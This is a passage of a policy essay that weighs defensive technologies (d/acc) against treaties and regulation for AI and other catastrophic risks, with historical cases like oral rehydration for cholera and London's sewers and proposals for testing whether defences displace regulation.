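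In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach" to policy, which compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one and concludes that the existing one has failed. Critics of d/acc do this when they compare an air filter that only half of buildings have installed with a treaty that every country signs and obeys, and defenders make the same mistake when they compare a bill that Congress has weakened with unfinished software.

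A fair comparison of remedies includes how likely each one is to happen. If a defence has an even chance of being widely adopted, and would then cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20 per cent, it cuts the risk by 10 per cent on average. A treaty that would cut the risk by 80 per cent, but has only a 10 per cent chance of being signed and kept, cuts it by 8 per cent on average. In that case the defence would be worth building even if it ruled out the treaty.

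If the treaty has a 30 per cent chance, its expected benefit is 24 per cent, and displacement starts to matter. The defence still makes people safer overall unless work on it pushes the treaty's chance below about 19 per cent. A critic therefore has to claim that the treaty is fairly likely and that defensive work would greatly reduce its chance. The AI Futures Project put the chance of its own proposed deal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

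### When the law is the quick fix

The belief that passing a law solves a problem deserves the name "regulatory solutionism". Few scholars use that phrase, but researchers who study children's safety online use a similar one, "techno-legal solutionism", for laws that impose a technical fix by ordering companies to remove a social harm through product redesign. *Nerd Harder* (2025) argues that such laws overestimate what design can do, because an app's features influence children's well-being but do not determine it.

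*Regulating AI* (2026) finds a similar habit in policy reports from American states. They treat AI as unavoidable and its dangers as fixable through regulation, and they reduce the problem of biased algorithms to a requirement for risk assessments. LPE Project's *How Not to Regulate Digital Platforms* comes closest to Morozov's complaint. It accuses the people who study and regulate platforms of concentrating on solutions before describing the problem.

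Laws can also move harm elsewhere. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that rules aimed at particular uses or technical features push risk towards unregulated fields and less visible companies, while audits and certificates create "a false sense of control". Similarly, Kaplan expected that if developers capped only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into the later one.

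Supporters of regulation can fairly answer that a sensible law is only a beginning, since it needs inspectors, courts and later amendments, as the ozone treaty did. But supporters of d/acc can say the same of a sensible tool, and Buterin did when he wrote that his defences did not yet deal with superintelligence. A critic who judges laws by their best examples should therefore judge tools the same way.

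*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further and recommends that legislators do less. It would leave judges to develop the law case by case, because forecasts about technology are unreliable and early laws invite regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. This is reasonable advice for ordinary harms but poor advice about a catastrophe, because a judge can rule only after somebody has brought a case.

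### Symptoms before causes

Even if a tool treats only the symptoms of a problem, it does not follow that the causes must be addressed first. Critics often object to tools that leave the causes alone. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), for example, notes that geoengineering acts on the effects of climate change and not on its causes.

In 1971 cholera broke out among refugees from the war in Bangladesh. At a crowded hospital in Bangaon, just inside India, the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis ran short of intravenous fluid and gave patients sugar and salts dissolved in water. Deaths fell from as much as 30 per cent of patients to under 4 per cent. The drink replaced the water patients lost, but it didn't kill the bacterium or do anything about the dirty water, the poverty or the war. But relatives could give it to patients without the agreement of the people who had caused the war. Similarly,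 a hospital can secure its computers without a hostile government's consent, while a treaty needs that government's signature.

Treating symptoms also gives people more time to address the cause. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that would be disastrous if nothing stopped it. Without a defence, the chance of getting through twenty years unharmed is about 12 per cent. A defence that stops nine attacks in ten raises it to 82 per cent, though over a century the chance still falls to about 37 per cent. The critics are right that a cause left alone will probably lead to disaster in the end, but twenty fairly safe years would be very valuable to anyone negotiating a treaty.

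The strongest argument against treating symptoms first is that relief can remove the pressure to fix the cause. In the summer of 1858 the sewage in the Thames smelled so bad that staff at the Houses of Parliament soaked the curtains in chloride of lime. The lime did little, and within weeks Parliament approved the money for Joseph Bazalgette's sewers. If the lime had worked, members would have had less reason to build them.

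The danger is greatest when relief reaches only the people who could deal with the cause. Lime in the curtains would have protected members of Parliament and nobody else in London. If a government put germ-killing lamps in its own offices but not in schools, ministers would have less to fear from a pandemic while pupils would be no safer. Buterin insists on defences that anybody can copy, which gives some protection against this, provided people actually get them.

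The cause of a problem can also be hard to identify, as it was with the sewers. Many of Bazalgette's backers believed that smell spread cholera. They were wrong, but the sewers worked because they carried filth away from the drinking water. Buterin cites nineteenth-century water engineers as a model for cleaning indoor air. Requiring everyone to agree on the cause before anyone acts would have delayed the sewers, and it would delay most defences against AI, since people still disagree over whether the main danger is misaligned systems, reckless companies or armed forces.

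Relief can also create dependence. If countries sprayed the upper atmosphere for decades while emissions continued, and then stopped, most of the warming that the spraying had masked would arrive within a few years. Climate scientists call this termination shock. Defences against AI carry a similar risk if the world comes to rely on them while the systems they guard against keep getting stronger.

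### How to refute the charge

If no evidence could clear a project of solutionism, the word would be only an insult. The dispute over carbon removal suggests what evidence could do so. *Beyond 'doing both'* criticises companies and governments that say the world must both remove carbon and cut emissions, but do not say how much of each. It calls on them to state how small a part removal can play, what limits it and which cuts must happen anyway. It also calls for separate targets for cuts and removals, so that nobody can use a promise about one to excuse a failure on the other. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, similarly suggest that separate legal requirements could help stop removal from delaying cuts.

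A d/acc project could meet the same standard. Its supporters would describe the problem before choosing the tool and keep to that description if the tool disappointed, unlike the Dutch officials behind the contact-tracing app. They would say how much of the risk the tool covers and who is responsible for the rest. Buterin does this fairly well for airborne disease, where he gives an estimate for each measure and admits that some may be unrealistic to deploy. He does it much less well for info defence, where he does not estimate how much deception his tools would prevent. He has also not proposed separate targets for defences and political measures.

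Researchers could test displacement directly by showing the case for d/acc, in both a balanced and a boastful version, to a random half of a group of voters and legislative staff, and then asking everyone whether they support a hardware treaty. Both sides should agree beforehand how large a fall in support would count as displacement, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did when they set bounds on the effect they were looking for. The nudge experiments suggest that the boastful version would reduce support more.

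Critics who think the damage happens inside governments and companies could reasonably ask for a different test. They could look for officials or companies that cite a tool when they drop or delay a rule, as happened with the coal plants. A law that requires the tool would be evidence against their view, as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will be when its rules on security updates take effect in December 2027.

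The location checks for AI chips will be a good test of the displacement charge, because their supporters already reassure Nvidia that the bill requires no kill switch. Critics will have a clear case of displacement if Congress later gives the checks as its reason for refusing a wider agreement on hardware, while d/acc's defenders will have an equally clear case against the charge if inspectors use the checks to enforce such an agreement.
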